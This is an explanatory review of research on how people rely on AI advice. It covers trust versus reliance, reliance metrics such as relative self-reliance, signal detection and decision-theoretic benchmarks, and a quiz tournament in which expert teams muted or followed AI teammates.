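# Appropriate reliance on AI advice in live decision tasks: when people follow, ignore or revise, and what static benchmarks miss

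## What does relying on AI advice involve, and how is it studied?

Reliance on AI advice refers to how a person responds to an answer, or an offer to answer, from an AI system. They may follow it, ignore it, or use it to revise an answer they already had. Researchers in psychology and human-computer interaction study when people do each of these and whether they benefit. Much of their vocabulary comes from earlier work on autopilots, alarms and industrial controllers.

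*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes one such decision from a live quiz tournament. A team of human players had to name the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, and agreed on nitrogen. Before learning whether they were right, they saw the answers of their two AI teammates, each with a short explanation. One answered carbon, with a stated confidence of 93%, and the other nitrogen, with 87%. The team then had to give one final answer, and could keep nitrogen, switch to carbon or choose something else. They kept nitrogen, which was correct, since boron is element 5, fluorine is element 9 and the midpoint is 7. The more confident AI had used the right method but made an arithmetic error. Nitrogen was both the team's *initial answer*, the one people give before they see any advice, and its *final answer*, the one that counts.

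### Trust and reliance

The players' choice alone doesn't show how much they trusted either AI, because trust is an attitude, reliance is a behaviour, and fairly often the two don't match. In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See defined trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. They borrowed a model from social psychology in which beliefs about a machine shape a person's attitude towards it, the attitude shapes their intention to use it, and the intention leads to use if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic system and intend to switch it on, but have no time to do so, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves.

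People can also rely on advice without trusting the adviser. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a bank customer who distrusts the adviser but still concludes that following the advice is the best option. More recent work also separates trust from reliance, though definitions of trust vary. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) ties trust to a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which would be closer to an intention than an attitude in Lee and See's chain, but both treat reliance as an action.

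Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and distinguished *perceived* trust, which people report in questionnaires, from *demonstrated* trust, which researchers infer from behavior and which overlaps heavily with reliance. Someone can report high trust in a system simply because it tends to agree with them, in which case their rating doesn't show whether they would reject its wrong answers.

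### Delegation and adoption

The nitrogen decision was about *adoption*, because the players saw the AI's answer before choosing not to use it. *Delegation* means letting the AI answer without first seeing its answer. The same tournament tested this with a second type of question, which a moderator read aloud clue by clue while any player, human or AI, could buzz in and answer for the team. A team that doubted an AI teammate could mute it beforehand. Leaving it unmuted was delegation, and the team learned its answer only once it had counted.

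A muted AI still offered suggestions on the questions where the team conferred. A team could therefore refuse to let an AI answer on its behalf and still take its advice, which makes sense if the AI knows a lot but buzzes too early. People deciding whether to delegate can use the AI's track record and the topic, while people deciding whether to adopt an answer can also check it against what they know and read the explanation.

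Researchers use the word "delegation" in different ways. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, also count accepting a proposed answer as delegation, and contrast it with consultation, where a person collects ideas from an AI and keeps full control over the result. Baines, Dalal and colleagues (2024), in *Advice from artificial intelligence*, distinguish advisory AI, which leaves the decision to the person, from systems that act themselves. They also note an intermediate type that acts until a human overseer overrides it, and an unmuted quiz teammate is close to this. With software agents, delegation can mean handing over a whole task, which *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) treats as a different act from taking advice because the agent may also plan and carry out actions. A person who delegates in this sense gives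 up a series of choices and may never look at most of them.

### Misuse and disuse

Engineers faced these problems well before chatbots. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley described four ways people deal with automation. *Use* is switching it on or off voluntarily. *Misuse* is relying on it too much, for instance by ceasing to monitor it. *Disuse* is neglecting it. *Abuse* is when designers or managers automate a function without regard for the effects on the people left in charge. Parasuraman and Riley traced much disuse to false alarms, which can far outnumber real ones even when a device is rarely wrong. Suppose a fault occurs in one hour out of a thousand, and the alarm goes off wrongly in 1% of the other hours. The crew will hear about ten false alarms for every real one, and they will learn to ignore the alarm.

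Lee and See illustrate both failures with real cases. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit of using them. Lee and See argued that trust should match a machine's capability, change noticeably as that capability changes, and attach to particular functions and moments rather than to the system as a whole. For example, an operator who trusts an autopilot in cruise and watches it closely on approach meets that standard better than one who has a single, roughly correct opinion of it.

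Research on AI advice applies the same two errors to single answers. *Over-reliance* is following the AI when it is wrong and the person was right, or would have been without the advice. *Under-reliance* is failing to use a correct AI answer when the person's own answer is wrong. *Appropriate reliance* is following the AI when that is the better choice and not otherwise, though researchers disagree about the exact standard and the formulas for it.

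### The judge and the advisor

To observe such errors, researchers needed an experiment, and psychologists who studied advice between people already had one. Sniezek and Buckley (1995), in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*, introduced the judge-advisor system. The "judge" is responsible for the decision; the "advisor" supplies an opinion and has no further say. In the common version the judge estimates a number, sees the advisor's estimate and may then revise. Take the year in which the Suez Canal opened, a question from this literature. A judge who first writes 1850, hears 1880 from the advisor and settles on 1865 has moved 15 of the 30 years between them. The *weight of advice* is that fraction:

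weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate) = 15 / 30 = 0.5

A weight of 0 means the judge ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully. Quiz answers and diagnoses usually allow no compromise, so the judge either keeps the initial answer or switches to the advisor's. *Algorithm, expert, or both*, a 2025 experiment with a machine-learning model as the advisor, adapted the procedure to yes-or-no decisions. Participants rated their confidence in each initial decision from 0 to 100 and received advice only when it contradicted that decision.

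The size of a revision measures reliance rather than trust under Lee and See's distinction, although *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* treats it as a measure of trust. People revise their judgments for more than one reason. Harvey and Fischer (1997), in *Taking advice*, distinguish accepting help because someone has offered it, improving one's judgment, and sharing responsibility. Only improving one's judgment depends on thinking the advisor knows something useful.

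The method also has limitations that carry over to research on AI advice. Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues (2023) reviewed 143 articles in *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions*. In the typical laboratory study, the advisor is anonymous, the decision takes minutes, and at most a small payment depends on it. Participants usually cannot choose whether to get advice. About 69% of the articles dealt with how people use advice and only 29% with how it is sought or given, so there is least research on questions close to delegation. Cillo, Sessa and colleagues (2026) still use the method in *The role of expectations and explicit accuracy information* to compare advice from algorithms, human experts and systems that combine the two.

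### Answer-first and concurrent designs

The judge-advisor procedure is an *answer-first* design, because people commit to an answer before they see the advice. In a *concurrent* design, the advice appears with the question. Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022) compared the two designs in *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, where they call the answer-first design "sequential", and included a control condition with no AI.

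In the answer-first design, each person answers the same question before and after seeing the AI's advice, so researchers can count how often people switch. Schemmer and colleagues also insist on this design for an ethical reason. When a final decision is wrong, it matters whether the advice led the person to abandon a correct answer or the person would have been wrong anyway. The evidence is imperfect, since a second look can change an answer without any advice, and committing to an answer first may alter how people treat the advice. In practice, few people at work write down their own answer before looking at the software's. Yet 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used the answer-first design, and only four used the concurrent one (some used both).

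Concurrent experiments look more like ordinary use, and they are harder to interpret. If a person's answer matches the AI's, either the advice persuaded them or they would have said the same thing unprompted. The control condition helps to separate the two. Tejeda and colleagues had each participant alternate between blocks of pictures with and without AI help, and estimated from the unaided blocks how likely each person was to classify a given picture correctly. Call that probability *p*, and call *s* the probability that someone who disagrees with the AI switches to its answer. On pictures where the AI is right, the chance of a correct final answer is then

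*p* + (1 − *p*) × *s*

because the person either had it right already or had it wrong and switched. If people manage 60% unaided and 80% with correct advice on such pictures, *s* comes out at 0.5: they took the advice in half of the cases where they needed it. This simplified calculation treats the pictures as equally hard, whereas the full model allows for differences in skill, difficulty and confidence. Either way it assumes that people privately form their own answer and then compare. Someone who reads the AI's answer first and only asks whether it looks plausible does no such thing, and for that person *s* describes a step that never took place.

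Neither design captures delegation, because in both of them people see the AI's answer before they decide.

### Baselines, benchmarks and calibration

To tell whether the AI helped, we need three figures for the same questions, because how often people switch does not show this. *Human-alone accuracy* is the share of questions that people get right without the AI, *AI-alone accuracy* is the share that the AI gets right by itself, and *team accuracy* is the share that people get right using the AI. Human-alone accuracy comes from the initial answers in an answer-first experiment and from the control condition in a concurrent one.

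Suppose a person scores 60% alone, the AI scores 75% alone, and the person scores 70% with the AI's help. The AI has improved the person's score by ten points, but the person would have done better still by copying it every time. *Complementarity* is a stricter condition, which requires the team to be more accurate than both the person alone and the AI alone. A study that compares the team only with unaided people cannot establish it. With two AI teammates, as in the quiz, there is also more than one way to calculate the AI-alone figure. One can pick an AI at random for each question, or count the pair as correct whenever either of them is right.

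A *static benchmark* is a fixed set of questions that researchers use to score an AI working alone. SQuAD, a widely used reading-comprehension set, is one example. The score measures the AI's accuracy, but not whether the AI gets the same questions wrong as people do, or whether people would notice its mistakes.

People might notice more of them if the AI's stated confidence were informative. *Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and how often the AI is right. For example, about nine in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence should be correct. One confident error, like carbon at 93%, doesn't show poor calibration, since a perfectly calibrated system would get about seven in every hundred answers wrong at that level. But the players were comparing two different systems, and preferring 93% to 87% makes sense only if a given percentage corresponds to the same accuracy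 in both. Lee and See use "calibration" to mean the match between a person's trust and a machine's capability. A user can trust an AI far too much even when its stated confidence is well calibrated.

### Why a live task differs from a questionnaire

Teams in the quiz tournament risked losing points when they left an AI teammate unmuted, whereas a participant who rates an AI as "trustworthy" on a scale loses nothing if the rating is wrong. A correct buzz earned ten points. A wrong buzz before the end of the question lost five and shut the whole team out of that question, along with the chance at the three bonus parts that followed. The penalty was the same whether a human or an AI buzzed.

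Time pressure also changes the decision. A human player who buzzed had to answer at once, without consulting anyone. This can create the gap Lee and See describe between intention and behaviour, since a person may intend to weigh the AI's explanation but run out of time to read it. A questionnaire filled in afterwards records, at best, what the person intended.

People also revise their opinion of an AI as they use it. The quiz players knew the AIs only by nicknames such as "RodeRunner" and "Magicarp", and had to work out over the rounds which ones were worth having. Biswas and colleagues describe a standard for how fast such opinions should change, which treats a person's starting belief as an imaginary track record. Someone who starts as if they had seen the AI get 7 out of 10 right, then sees it fail twice, should now expect it to be right 7 times out of 12, or 58%. If the imaginary record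 was 70 out of 100, the same two failures should lower the expectation only to 69%. Two people can therefore see the same failures and reasonably disagree about whether to mute the AI. A single trust rating at the end of a session would not show how each person's opinion had changed.

Many experiments on AI advice lack some of these features. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 recruited novices, often crowd workers with no stake in the subject, and seven simulated the AI instead of running one. Simulation lets the experimenter control when the advice is wrong, but participants then learn a scripted pattern of errors instead of a real system's.

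## When is reliance appropriate, and how is it measured?

Researchers disagree on how to judge whether following the AI was the better choice. Some look at whether the answer turned out to be right. Others consider whether following the AI was the better choice given what the person could have known at the time. The same decision can be appropriate by one standard but not the other.

In an invented example for comparing the measures, a person answers 100 yes-or-no questions, sees an AI's answer to each one and then gives a final answer. Before any advice, the person and the AI are both right on 50 questions, only the AI is right on 30, only the person is right on 10, and both are wrong on the other 10. The person alone is therefore right 60% of the time and the AI alone 80%. They disagree on 40 questions. The person switches to the AI's answer in 18 of the 30 cases where only the AI is right,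 keeps their own in 6 of the 10 cases where only they are right, and never changes an answer that the AI agrees with. The final score is 50 + 18 + 6 = 74.

### Counting outcomes

Schemmer and colleagues measure reliance with two rates. *Relative AI reliance* covers the cases where the initial answer is wrong and the advice is correct, and is the share of them that end with a correct answer. *Relative self-reliance* covers the cases where the initial answer is correct and the advice is wrong, and is again the share that end correct. In the example:

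relative AI reliance = 18 / 30 = 0.60

relative self-reliance = 6 / 10 = 0.60

The remaining 12 and 4 cases are under-reliance and over-reliance respectively.

Both rates leave out the questions on which the person and the AI agree. If someone answers yes, hears yes and sticks with yes, their answers don't show whether they relied on the AI. An older convention, which Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view and found in 10 of their 22 studies, includes these questions. It compares only the advice with the final answer, so a wrong final answer after wrong advice counts as over-reliance even if the person had made the same mistake before seeing the advice. Another ten studies used Schemmer and colleagues' rates. The last two assessed whether the AI's influence had helped or harmed. Under that scheme, a person who gives up a wrong answer for the AI's correct one shows "beneficial over-reliance",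 which Schemmer and colleagues call correct AI reliance. Two papers that report "over-reliance" may therefore have counted different things.

Schemmer and colleagues don't expect anyone to reach 1 on both rates, because some AI errors follow no pattern a person could spot. They reserve the term "appropriate reliance" for a separate yes-or-no test, which a team passes if it achieves complementarity. The person in the example fails with 74, and so would someone who copied the AI every time and scored exactly 80.

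The two rates need to be read together, because someone who always copies the AI has a relative AI reliance of 1 and a relative self-reliance of 0, and someone who always ignores it has the reverse. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, with advice from a fairly simple classifier called a support vector machine. The researchers picked the reviews so that half of the advice was wrong. Participants who saw no explanations had a relative self-reliance of 72%, which Schemmer and colleagues read as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But their relative AI reliance was only 30%, so when they disagreed with the AI, they followed it about as often when it was right (30%) as when it was wrong (28%). It seems more likely that they were reluctant to switch at all and could hardly tell good advice from bad.

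*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), which adapts the two rates to language models, adds a ratio that would have made this obvious. It divides the rate at which people follow correct advice by the rate at which they follow wrong advice, so 1 means they don't distinguish between the two. The ratio is about 1.05 for the hotel-review group and 0.60 / 0.40 = 1.5 for the person in the example. A higher ratio doesn't always mean a higher score, though. Someone who copies the AI every time gets a ratio of 1, the same as someone flipping coins, but scores six points more than the person in the example.

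Many studies report a simpler measure, the *switch fraction*, which is how often people change their initial answer to adopt the advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) groups it with weight of advice as a description of how people rely on an AI, and treats whether they should have relied on it as a harder question. The person in the example switched in 22 of 40 disagreements, and the switch fraction would be the same if all 22 switches had been mistakes.

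### What an error rate is a share of

In the example the person gave up a correct answer for a wrong one four times. A researcher could report this in several ways:

| The four errors as a share of | Rate |
|---|---|
| all questions | 4 of 100 = 4% |
| the times the person switched to the AI's answer | 4 of 22 = 18% |
| questions on which the AI was wrong | 4 of 20 = 20% |
| questions on which the AI was wrong and the person was initially right | 4 of 10 = 40% |

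Under the traditional view, the ten questions that both got wrong also count as over-reliance, and the rate becomes 14 of 20, or 70%.

All of these figures are correct, but they measure different things. An employer can use the 4% to see how many extra mistakes the advice caused. That figure depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong. If the AI made half as many errors, the figure would drop to around 2%, even if the person were just as easy to mislead. The 40% measures how easily wrong advice misleads the person when they started with the right answer. A low rate of over-reliance can therefore mean that people are careful, or just that the AI was rarely wrong.

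*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the difference can be. In the study, 240 people judged whether used-car prices were reasonable, with advice from GPT-5.1. The researchers chose the listings so that the AI was right on exactly 75% of them. Participants who saw only the AI's overall verdict accepted wrong advice in 14.1% of all trials. Since the AI was wrong in 25% of trials, they accepted about 56% of the wrong advice they received. Some of them would have made the same mistake unaided, but the study can't show how many because its design was concurrent and recorded no initial answers.

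A single overall figure can mislead in the other direction, by making greater agreement with the AI look like better judgment. Mishra and colleagues measure appropriate reliance as the share of final decisions that are correct, which is the same as team accuracy. It rose from 61.8% to 66.9% when participants also saw the AI's separate verdicts on the photographs and on the technical details, along with explanations. Agreement with correct advice rose from 67.8% to 77.4%, but rejection of wrong advice fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. People had mostly just become more likely to agree with the AI, which raised accuracy because the AI was usually right (copying it on every car would have scored 75%). Mishra and colleagues interpret the result the same way.

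### Good decisions with bad outcomes

All the measures so far assess reliance in hindsight. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that this is the wrong way to judge a decision. They imagine a person who is historically right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure, following the AI is clearly sensible. But if this is the one case in 100,000 where the AI is wrong, an outcome-based measure counts it as over-reliance. In another example, two loan applications are identical and the AI predicts that neither borrower will default. One borrower repays and the other doesn't. An outcome-based measure would count following the AI as appropriate for the first application and inappropriate for the second, although nobody could have told them apart in advance.

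Fok and Weld call the hindsight standard *outcome-graded* reliance. They prefer *strategy-graded* reliance, which is appropriate if the person accepts the AI's answer when the AI is expected to outperform them and rejects it otherwise.

They also show that people can have a good outcome-graded record of reliance and still get poor results. Avery and Blake sort images into 1,000 categories. Without help, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%. Their AI is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let both of them recognise every correct answer it gives. They accept those answers and work out the rest themselves. Both have then relied on the AI almost perfectly, but Avery ends up with 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% and Blake with 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%.

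I think the objection is decisive for a single decision, and it should make anyone wary of blaming a person for "over-reliance" on the basis of one answer. It matters less for rates over many decisions, because luck evens out and a person who makes better bets will usually have better rates. But nobody knows how high the rates could have been. A relative self-reliance of 0.60 might reflect carelessness, or it might be close to the best anyone could manage with the information on the screen.

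The strategy standard is also incomplete, because what a person should expect depends on what they know. Fok and Weld consider several possibilities. Someone who knows only the track records should always follow whichever party has the better one, and so can never outperform that party. Someone who can also see the details of the case may do better, like a photographer who overrides the camera's automatic exposure in snow. The recommendation itself can also be informative. If an AI almost never raises a false alarm, it makes sense to accept its alarms and check the cases it passes. Anyone judging a strategy therefore needs to state which of these kinds of information the person had.

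### Comparing people with an ideal decision-maker

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) show how to calculate the strategy standard. They imagine a rational decision-maker who sees the question, the person's own answer and the AI's answer, and must choose one of the two answers. This decision-maker knows how often the person and the AI are each right in every kind of situation, and always picks the answer with the higher expected score.

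The framework needs five quantities:

- The *reliance level* is the probability that someone chooses the AI's answer, given that it differs from their own.
- The *rational baseline* is the better of two fixed policies, always following the AI or always following the person.
- The *rational benchmark* is the expected score of the rational decision-maker, who can choose case by case.
- The *mis-reliant rational benchmark* is the best expected score for a rational decision-maker who has to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did.
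- *Behavioural performance* is the real person's expected score.

Suppose the example includes a visible cue, such as the topic. Of the 40 disagreements, 30 are about science, where the AI is right 27 times, and 10 are about sport, where it is right 3 times. Always copying the AI scores 80, which is the rational baseline. The rational decision-maker takes the AI's answer on science and the person's on sport, and scores 50 + 27 + 7 = 84.

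The real person followed the AI in 22 of the 40 disagreements, a reliance level of 55%, whereas the ideal level is 30 of 40, or 75%. With only 22 switches, the person would score highest by making them all on science questions, where each switch has a 90% chance of being right. That gives 22 × 0.9 = 19.8 correct answers. On the other eight science questions, the person keeps their own answer and is right 10% of the time, which adds 0.8. The sport questions add 7, so the total is 50 + 19.8 + 0.8 + 7 = 77.6.

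This divides the ten points between 84 and 74 into two parts. The person loses 84 − 77.6 = 6.4 points by following the AI too seldom, and 77.6 − 74 = 3.6 points by following it on the wrong questions. Guo and colleagues then divide each by the difference between the benchmark and the baseline, here 84 − 80 = 4, which is the most that combining the two could add over the better one alone:

reliance loss = (84 − 77.6) / 4 = 1.6

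discrimination loss = (77.6 − 74) / 4 = 0.9

Together they come to 2.5. Any total above 1 means the person scored below the baseline and would have done better to pick one party and stick with it.

The outcome-based rates look different next to these policies:

| Policy on the 40 disagreements | AI's answer taken | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always keep own answer | 0 | 0 | 1 | 60 |
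| The person in the example | 22 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 74 |
| Take the AI's answer on 22 science questions | 22 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 77.6 |
| Always take the AI's answer | 40 | 1 | 0 | 80 |
| Take the AI's answer on science, keep own on sport | 30 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 84 |

Even someone using the ideal policy follows the AI three times when it is wrong and rejects it three times when it is right. An outcome-based count treats these as six reliance errors, even though the person made no error of judgment.

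Guo and colleagues use "over-reliance" and "under-reliance" to describe the overall level of reliance, not individual answers. By their definition, the person in the example under-relies, even though four of that person's individual answers count as over-reliance. They think mixing the two senses has led to contradictions. Teams that score below the AI alone appear to have followed it too little, yet several studies of such teams report that most of the lost points came from accepting wrong advice.

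The distinction also affects how to address the problem. Guo and colleagues reanalysed a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. The original study had suggested that explanations failed to help because they made people over-rely on the AI. Guo and colleagues agreed that participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but found that this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss came from accepting the AI's answers on the wrong questions. Telling people to be more sceptical in general would not help them much in choosing which answers to accept.

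In another reanalysis, of Lai and Tan's 2019 experiment on fake hotel reviews, the rational benchmark was only slightly above the AI's score. The AI was so much better than the participants that their answers added almost nothing, and even an ideal decision-maker could hardly have achieved complementarity. Comparing the benchmark with the AI's score shows whether an experiment could have found complementarity.

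Estimating the benchmark is difficult. In the example the cue is simple and its accuracy is known, but in a real experiment each question may be a unique paragraph of text. Guo and colleagues calculate an upper bound by treating the data as if each question's features revealed exactly who was right, and a lower bound by grouping similar questions together. The choice of bound can matter a lot. If the person in the example could have known who was right on every question, the benchmark would be 90 and the best score with 22 switches would be 82. The total loss would rise from ten points to sixteen, eight of each kind, with no change in the person's behaviour. Guo and colleagues used the upper bound in their reanalyses and report that the lower one supported the same conclusions.

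The rational decision-maker also has an advantage over most people, because it knows from the first question that the AI is right on 90% of the science disagreements. A participant who gets no feedback may never find out. Scoring below 84 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that someone reasoned badly. The framework also has narrower limits, which Guo and colleagues acknowledge. It assumes that people form their own answer and look at the AI's, it doesn't fit estimates where people can compromise between the two, and it doesn't show whether poor discrimination comes from misjudging the AI or oneself.

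### Signal detection

Signal detection theory offers a way to separate discrimination from general willingness without any ideal decision-maker. Psychologists use it to distinguish how well an observer can tell a signal from noise and how ready they are to report one. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to disagreements with an AI, and treat correct advice as the signal. The *hit rate* is how often people follow correct advice that contradicts them, which is the same as relative AI reliance. The *false alarm rate* is how often they follow wrong advice that contradicts them, which is 1 minus relative self-reliance. The two measures are

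*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false alarm rate)]

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that *z*(0.5) is 0, *z*(0.6) is about 0.25 and *z*(0.4) about −0.25. A *d′* of 0 means that people can't tell correct advice from wrong advice at all. A positive *c* means a tendency to reject advice, and a negative one a tendency to accept it.

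For the person in the example, *d′* is about 0.51 and *c* is 0, so they discriminate weakly and lean neither way. They would do better to lean towards the AI, because it is right in 30 of the 40 disagreements. With discrimination this weak, the best *c* is about −2.2, which means taking the AI's answer almost every time and scoring just over 80. The person who goes by topic has a *d′* of 1.81 and a *c* of −0.38. Better discrimination makes it worthwhile to reject the AI more often.

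Berger and colleagues analysed ten datasets, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. The AIs were mostly specialised classifiers, and the only chatbot was ChatGPT 3.5. When the AI contradicted people, they adopted its answer in 34% of cases where it was right and rejected it in 80% of cases where it was wrong. Those averages give a *d′* of about 0.43 and a *c* of about 0.63, so people discriminated poorly between right and wrong advice and leaned towards rejecting both. They should have leaned towards accepting it, because the AI was right in roughly six out of ten of these disagreements. As with the hotel reviews, the 80% on its own would overstate how well people judged the advice, because they also rejected most of the advice that was right.

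*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) uses the same symbols differently. In the study, 290 people judged whether a certain theme was present in sets of 16 words. The simulated AI advice was based on GPT-4 outputs and was correct 70% of the time. The signal was the theme, so *c* measured how much evidence people needed before they answered "present". Accuracy did not differ significantly between the conditions, but people who saw the AI's recommendations needed less evidence than people without an AI. If the task were identifying suspects, the case Benk and Miller have in mind, they would make more false accusations and fewer omissions. Neither an accuracy score nor a measure of how often people follow advice would detect the shift.

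Signal detection also needs a fair number of cases in which the AI is wrong, and good AIs make few mistakes. In the example, the false alarm rate is based on only ten questions, so a different decision on one of them would move it from 0.40 to 0.30 or 0.50. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, used a Bayesian version of the method partly because it shows how uncertain each estimate is. Relative self-reliance is calculated from the same few cases, so it is just as sensitive to a single decision, and it gets harder to measure as AIs improve.

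### Why trust ratings are a poor substitute

Trust ratings are much easier to collect than behavioural measures, but they can miss differences in how people rely on AI advice. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 collected some kind of self-report alongside their behavioural measures. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, participants who saw which words had influenced the AI had a relative AI reliance of 39%, against 30% for those who didn't, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. Their average trust ratings on a seven-point scale were almost the same, at 4.40 and 4.45.

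Peters and Scharlau followed trust and performance over time. Their 131 participants sorted images into two categories, first without help and then, at least a day later in the laboratory versions, with advice from a simulated AI. The advice was right about 90% of the time at first, then worsened in steps to 75%, 60% and 45% before returning to 90%. Performance fell while the advice was worse and recovered fully afterwards, but reported trust fell and did not recover. Participants apparently ended up using the AI as much as before, even though they reported trusting it less.

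Participants who reported more trust switched to the AI's answer more often, with a correlation of 0.43. They gained more from correct advice (0.38) and lost more from wrong advice (−0.39), and their overall performance with the AI was, if anything, slightly worse. Peters and Scharlau measured trust crudely, with a single question, but a longer questionnaire would still record only a general opinion. Such an opinion can predict how often someone will follow an AI, but not on which questions.

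## What happened when expert quiz teams played with AI teammates?

Unusually, the same people faced both delegation and adoption in the tournament with the nitrogen question. The tournament grew out of QANTA ("Question Answering is Not a Trivial Activity"), a University of Maryland project that spent years building computers to play quizzes against people. Carroll (2026) reports in *Can AI and People Play Nice?* that four former *Jeopardy!* champions beat QANTA's system 190–160 in 2019. On a more recent set of questions, AI got about 70% right and people about 55%.

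In June 2025 the organisers put people and AIs on the same teams. They expected players to rely too heavily on the AIs, which were more accurate overall. According to Maryland Today's *Humans and AI Join Forces*, the organisers were surprised that skilled players often trusted their own knowledge over a conflicting AI answer, and were frequently right to do so.

### Teams and their AIs

Gor and colleagues pooled data from two tournaments, one in person and one online a week later. The 23 players' competitive experience ranged from one year to more than seven, and several had appeared on national game shows. They formed nine teams of up to three people and played 24 games. The winning team in each tournament received $150.

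The AIs came from a four-week open competition. Entrants submitted about 60 programs for the buzzer questions and 25 for the questions where teams confer, and the organisers tested them on 80 questions that the players never saw. They then paired each entrant's two best programs and kept the top eight pairs. Gor and colleagues count 16 AI agents, apparently counting the two programs in each pair separately. Some programs made a single call to a language model, while others chained up to four, with one model proposing an answer and another checking it. QANTA (2025) told entrants that the live match, not the leaderboard, would determine their systems' final ranking.

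Each team drafted two AI teammates. In the in-person tournament, teams drafted before each round, picking in order from lowest score to highest, then in reverse for their second pick. No two teams could have the same AI, so weaker teams had first choice of the AIs that seemed best. Online and in the playoffs, the two opponents drafted before each game.

The players seem to have judged fairly well which AIs were good. Gor and colleagues turned the draft picks into ratings and compared them with the points each AI earned. The rank correlation was 0.76 in person and 0.57 online, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. With only eight AIs in each tournament, the online figure was not statistically significant.

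### Questions that exploit AI weaknesses

The organisers paid people to write "adversarial" questions, which are hard for AI in ways that experts can exploit. QANTA's *2025 Competition Results* describes one about a rapper, with clues that pointed to other rappers. Another question described works by Clara Schumann, and AIs confidently answered Franz Liszt or Frédéric Chopin.

Even so, the questions favoured the AIs. Gor and colleagues classed 45% of the bonus questions as harder for humans, meaning that AI accuracy was more than 20 percentage points higher. Only 11% were harder for AIs by the same margin. Humans and AIs both got another 18% wrong most of the time, and the remaining 26% were about equally hard for both. Teams therefore had many more chances to gain from an AI than to be right when it was wrong.

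### Letting an AI buzz

The buzzer questions, or toss-ups, begin with obscure clues and get easier. Carroll gives the example of a question about *King Lear* that might open with a minor character and end by asking for the Shakespeare play about an aging king. After each word, every active AI produced its best guess and a decision on whether to buzz. One AI buzzed on a clue about a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat, answering "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to mute that AI for the rest of the game.

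Players answered 17.9% of toss-ups before any AI buzzed. They were wrong on 20.0% of their buzzes, while the AIs were wrong on 29.4% of theirs. Teams muted an AI less when it had recently done well. They muted AIs up to 30% more on topics such as music and spatial reasoning, where the AIs did worse.

To test whether muting helped, Gor and colleagues estimated how many toss-up points each team would have scored if it had muted its AIs earlier, later or never. They compared the teams' decisions with those of an "oracle", an imaginary player who knows in advance how every AI will do on every question. Eight of the nine teams scored more per game by muting than they would have by leaving both AIs on throughout, and they achieved 79% of the oracle's best possible gain. The exception was a strong team that muted too readily.

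The timing looks much worse. Only 9% of mutings matched the oracle's timing, while 73% came later and 18% earlier. The early ones came 9.8 questions too soon on average, about half a game.

A team can mute its AI teammate at a bad time and still get much of the benefit of muting it. In a hypothetical game, an AI answers questions 3 and 9 correctly and questions 6, 13 and 17 incorrectly. A right answer earns ten points and a wrong one loses five.

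| When the team mutes the AI | Points from the AI |
|---|---|
| Never | 5 |
| After question 6 | 5 |
| After question 9 (the oracle's choice) | 15 |
| After question 13 | 10 |

The team that waits until question 13 is late by the oracle's standard but still gets half of the possible gain. It had little reason to act sooner, because the AI had been right twice and wrong once. The 9% figure is a clear case of judging a decision by its outcome, which Fok and Weld object to. The early mutings are better evidence of poor judgment, because ten questions is a long time to go without a useful teammate.

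Gor and colleagues also report that teams muted AIs 3.4 questions too early on average, and suggest that teams gave up on them too soon. That average doesn't fit the paper's other figures. If 18% of mutings were 9.8 questions early and none were late, the average would be only 1.8 questions early, and the 73% that came late would reduce it further.

It's also unclear what counted as a muting. The 387 "delegation decisions" are responses to toss-ups, and Gor and colleagues report about 150 mutings in the appendix. According to the game description, a muted AI stays silent until the game ends, so four AIs in each of 24 games would allow at most 96 mutings. But in discussing the study's limits, they write that muting took an explicit action before each toss-up, which would allow many more.

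The estimated benefit of muting leaves out the bonus questions. A correct buzz earned the team a three-part bonus worth up to 30 points, or about 25 on average at the teams' eventual accuracy of about 82%. Muting an AI that would have been right could therefore lose a team far more points than estimated. But a wrong AI buzz also shut out human teammates who might have known the answer, and Gor and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how often this happened. Muting probably helped with the worst AIs, but by how much is uncertain.

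### What the teams scored on bonus questions

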